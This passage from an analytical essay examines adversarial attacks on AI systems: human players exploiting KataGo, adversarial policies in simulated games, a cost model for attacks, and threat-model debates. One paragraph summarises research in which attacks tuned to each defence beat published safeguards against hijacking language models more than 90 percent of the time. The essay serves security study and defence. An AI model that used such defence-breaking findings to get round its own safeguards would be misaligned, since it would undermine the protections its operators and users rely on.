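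Shin was in the position of an attacker facing a public program on someone else's server. He could practise in private beforehand but had only three games that counted. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo* reports that he trained against an AI of similar strength, at first without winning a single game at two stones, and then began to win more often. But International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports him saying that he had never beaten such a program in practice. The JoongAng report quotes him directly, so it is probably more reliable.

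The newspaper accounts describe no ring capture, no premature pass by KataGo and no gift of two stones. Before the match, Shin said that clever moves could lure an AI into mistakes in AlphaGo's time but that a player now had to rely on skill. The scores are also evidence against an exploit. Shin started about 18.5 points ahead, and his lead shrank in both games he won, to 4.5 points in the second and 11.5 in the third. Capturing a ring would have increased it.

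He did use what he had learned about KataGo's habits, with mixed results:

- In the first game, KataGo answered with an unusual approach move early on. Shin says in Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, that this one move made a month of preparation useless, and he resigned after 245 moves.
- In the second, he followed a known opening sequence of more than 50 moves without an error. By the end of it, a quarter of the board was settled, as Korea JoongAng Daily reports, which left KataGo less room to catch up.
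- In the third, he picked his first corner because KataGo always seemed to continue in a similar way after it, as he explains in Seoul Shinmun's *AI로 AI 잡았다… 승률 99% 끝까지 지킨 ‘신공지능’* (2026). He also says that he gave up his own style for purely defensive play.

Strong players also predict each other's openings as part of ordinary preparation. Shin's preparation resembled an adversarial policy in that he tailored his play to one opponent, but it did not depend on KataGo making a blunder.

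The match doesn't show whether the published exploits would have worked. KataGo could reportedly consider 26,000 variations in its 20 seconds. If a variation means a visit, this falls between two settings that Tseng and colleagues tested against the May 2024 network, where their adversary won 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 percent at 65,536. But the accounts don't name the network Tygem used, and it may have been one of the newer, larger ones that Tseng's team did not attack. Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently, even with two stones.

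A month later, another top player, Ke Jie, said on a livestream that a player can now beat top Go programs by pretending to be stupid. Ke had lost all three of his games against AlphaGo in 2017. According to iFeng's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a user-uploaded article, he said that researchers set a very weak AI against strong ones, and people then found that they could do the same by playing messy moves until the strong program wore itself out. He added that a person can win this way even after giving the AI nine stones.

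This sounds like the ring exploit. Wang's team also used a weak program, and the team's expert also beat a KataGo bot that had nine extra stones. But the article gives no game record, program version or search setting, so this is only Ke's claim. He also said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the weakness. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so nobody can check this by playing it.

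Lee Sedol's one win against AlphaGo may have been closer to an attack on a closed system. According to the Kyunghyang Shinmun column *신공지능*, Lee said on television in April 2026 that his winning move in the fourth game was a trick he tried because he could hardly win by normal play. He had no copy of AlphaGo to test the move on and had only the three games he had already lost to go on.

### Physical and financial systems

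An opponent of a self-driving car or a trading program usually has no copy of the network and can't restart after a mistake. Wang and colleagues say failures like KataGo's could have dire consequences in both kinds of system, but they attacked neither. The other game experiments covered here also take place in simulators.

An attacker could train in a substitute simulator, but the simulator would have to reproduce the physical world closely enough, and the substitute victim would have to share the real victim's weakness. Gleave and colleagues avoided both problems by attacking the actual victim in the simulator it had trained in. Their blocker wins by lying in a particular contorted posture, and nobody has shown that a posture like this would still topple a real robot with slightly different joints and sensors. Casper's attack, which uses recorded football games, was designed for this situation,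 but there is little evidence that it finds weaknesses particular to one victim.

Markets are harder still for the attacker. A Go player sees every move the victim makes, whereas a trader sees prices and orders that mix the actions of many participants. Peng and colleagues' neutral units are closest to the trader's position because they see only their own surroundings, but they still learn after each game whether the victims failed, while a trader may never learn how much a rival program lost.

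Failed attempts also cost money or expose the attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend building threat models around costs, because a real attacker won't launch an attack that is too expensive. A simple way to write this down is to let C be the cost of finding the attack, w its win rate, G the gain from a success and L the loss from a failure. If the attacker can use it n times before the victim changes, the attack pays when

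n · [ w · G − (1 − w) · L ] > C

The part in brackets is positive only if w is greater than L/(G + L). Losing a game on a public Go server does the attacker almost no harm, so even an attack that rarely wins can be worth repeating. If the loss from a failure is nine times the gain from a success, the attack has to work more than 90 percent of the time. An attack with a 72 percent win rate, like the cyclic-adversary's against KataGo at ten million visits, would then lose money on average, however often the attacker repeated it.

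The formula also suggests two defenses besides making the victim more robust. Quick repairs reduce n, and bans or prosecution raise L. Neither helps when the attacker downloads the program and beats it in private, or when the attacker wants to cause damage and doesn't care about their own losses.

### How strong an attacker should an experiment assume?

Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how the system works. The idea goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The same argument applies to AI systems because their details can leak. An employee can take the weights, a customer can work out how the system behaves, and the developer may publish an old version. If the defence relies on keeping the network secret, a leak is hard to undo, because a developer can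 replace a stolen key in minutes but may need months to retrain a network.

Even without a leak, an attacker may not need access to the secret network. Wang and colleagues suggest that someone could learn an attack on an open-source system and use it on a closed one, as humans have done with the ring exploit. Hiding the network would then protect against a weakness only if other available programs don't have the same weakness.

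Testing a defence with weak attackers can also give very misleading results. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences meant to stop people from misusing or hijacking a language model. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Attacks that the team tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. Against two of them, a fixed set of known attacks succeeded as rarely as 1 percent of the time, while the tuned attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. The team also ran a contest with over 500 people, who beat the defences in every scenario they faced.

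Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has a large amount of computing power, because they wanted to test whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. They don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day. They consider attackers with full access to the model, attackers who can query it and see its output probabilities, and attackers who see only the generated text. Someone using an ordinary hosted service is usually in the last group. The results show that fixed attacks greatly overstated the robustness of these defences, but they don't show how often an attacker with one account and a few hundred queries would succeed.

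Critics of this approach object that few real attackers resemble the ones in the papers. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident that came from adversarial examples or from an attacker who computed gradients. They also examined phishing pages that had left a company's detector uncertain in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the training data, and a smaller set that they examined more closely used tricks known for decades. Because the sample included only pages on which the detector was unsure, it would have missed any attack that fooled the detector completely. In their slides, they wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

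Other researchers make the same point about particular fields. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders cannot access the gradients of a deployed network intrusion detector, and that these detectors aren't designed for outsiders to query. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) considers attacks on these detectors especially impractical when the detector keeps changing. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks documented as "real-world" and finds that academics carried out some of them without malice, so it is unclear who would want to launch such attacks maliciously.

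The objection about gradients hardly applies to adversarial policies, because neither Gleave's adversaries nor Wang's took gradients through the victim. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) adds that an attacker without gradients could run much the same search by trying random changes. But the objection about access does apply, because an outsider can't play a million games against most closed systems.

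In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) ask researchers who claim to study security to name at least one real system and one motivated attacker that fit the rules their experiments assume. They don't object to strong attackers as such. In their best-known example, anyone can knock over a stop sign, which takes no expertise and always works, yet many papers assume an attacker who makes tiny changes to the sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. The robot experiments are hard to justify by the same test, because someone who wants a real robot to fall could probably push it.

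Gilmer and colleagues also ask who moves first and whether the game repeats. Spam filtering repeats constantly, so a filter that learns from current spam is useful even though spammers will change their methods. Similarly, retraining against a known attack helps a server operator, who can retrain again next week, more than it helps the owner of a downloaded program who never updates it.

Strong attackers and realistic ones are mostly useful for different purposes. To find out whether a defence works, a developer should test it against the strongest attacker available, because a defence that survives will probably also survive weaker ones. To choose between defences, a developer needs to know who is likely to attack and how. Preparing for an unlikely attacker can do harm. When Gleave and colleagues retrained their runner against an adversary, it began to lose more often to an ordinary blocker.

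For Go programs the two approaches give nearly the same answer, because the strong attacker is realistic. For a trading program or a robot whose network has never left the company, the strong attacker shows what could happen after a leak. A test under that assumption is still worth running, but its win rate is not the chance that an outsider would succeed today.
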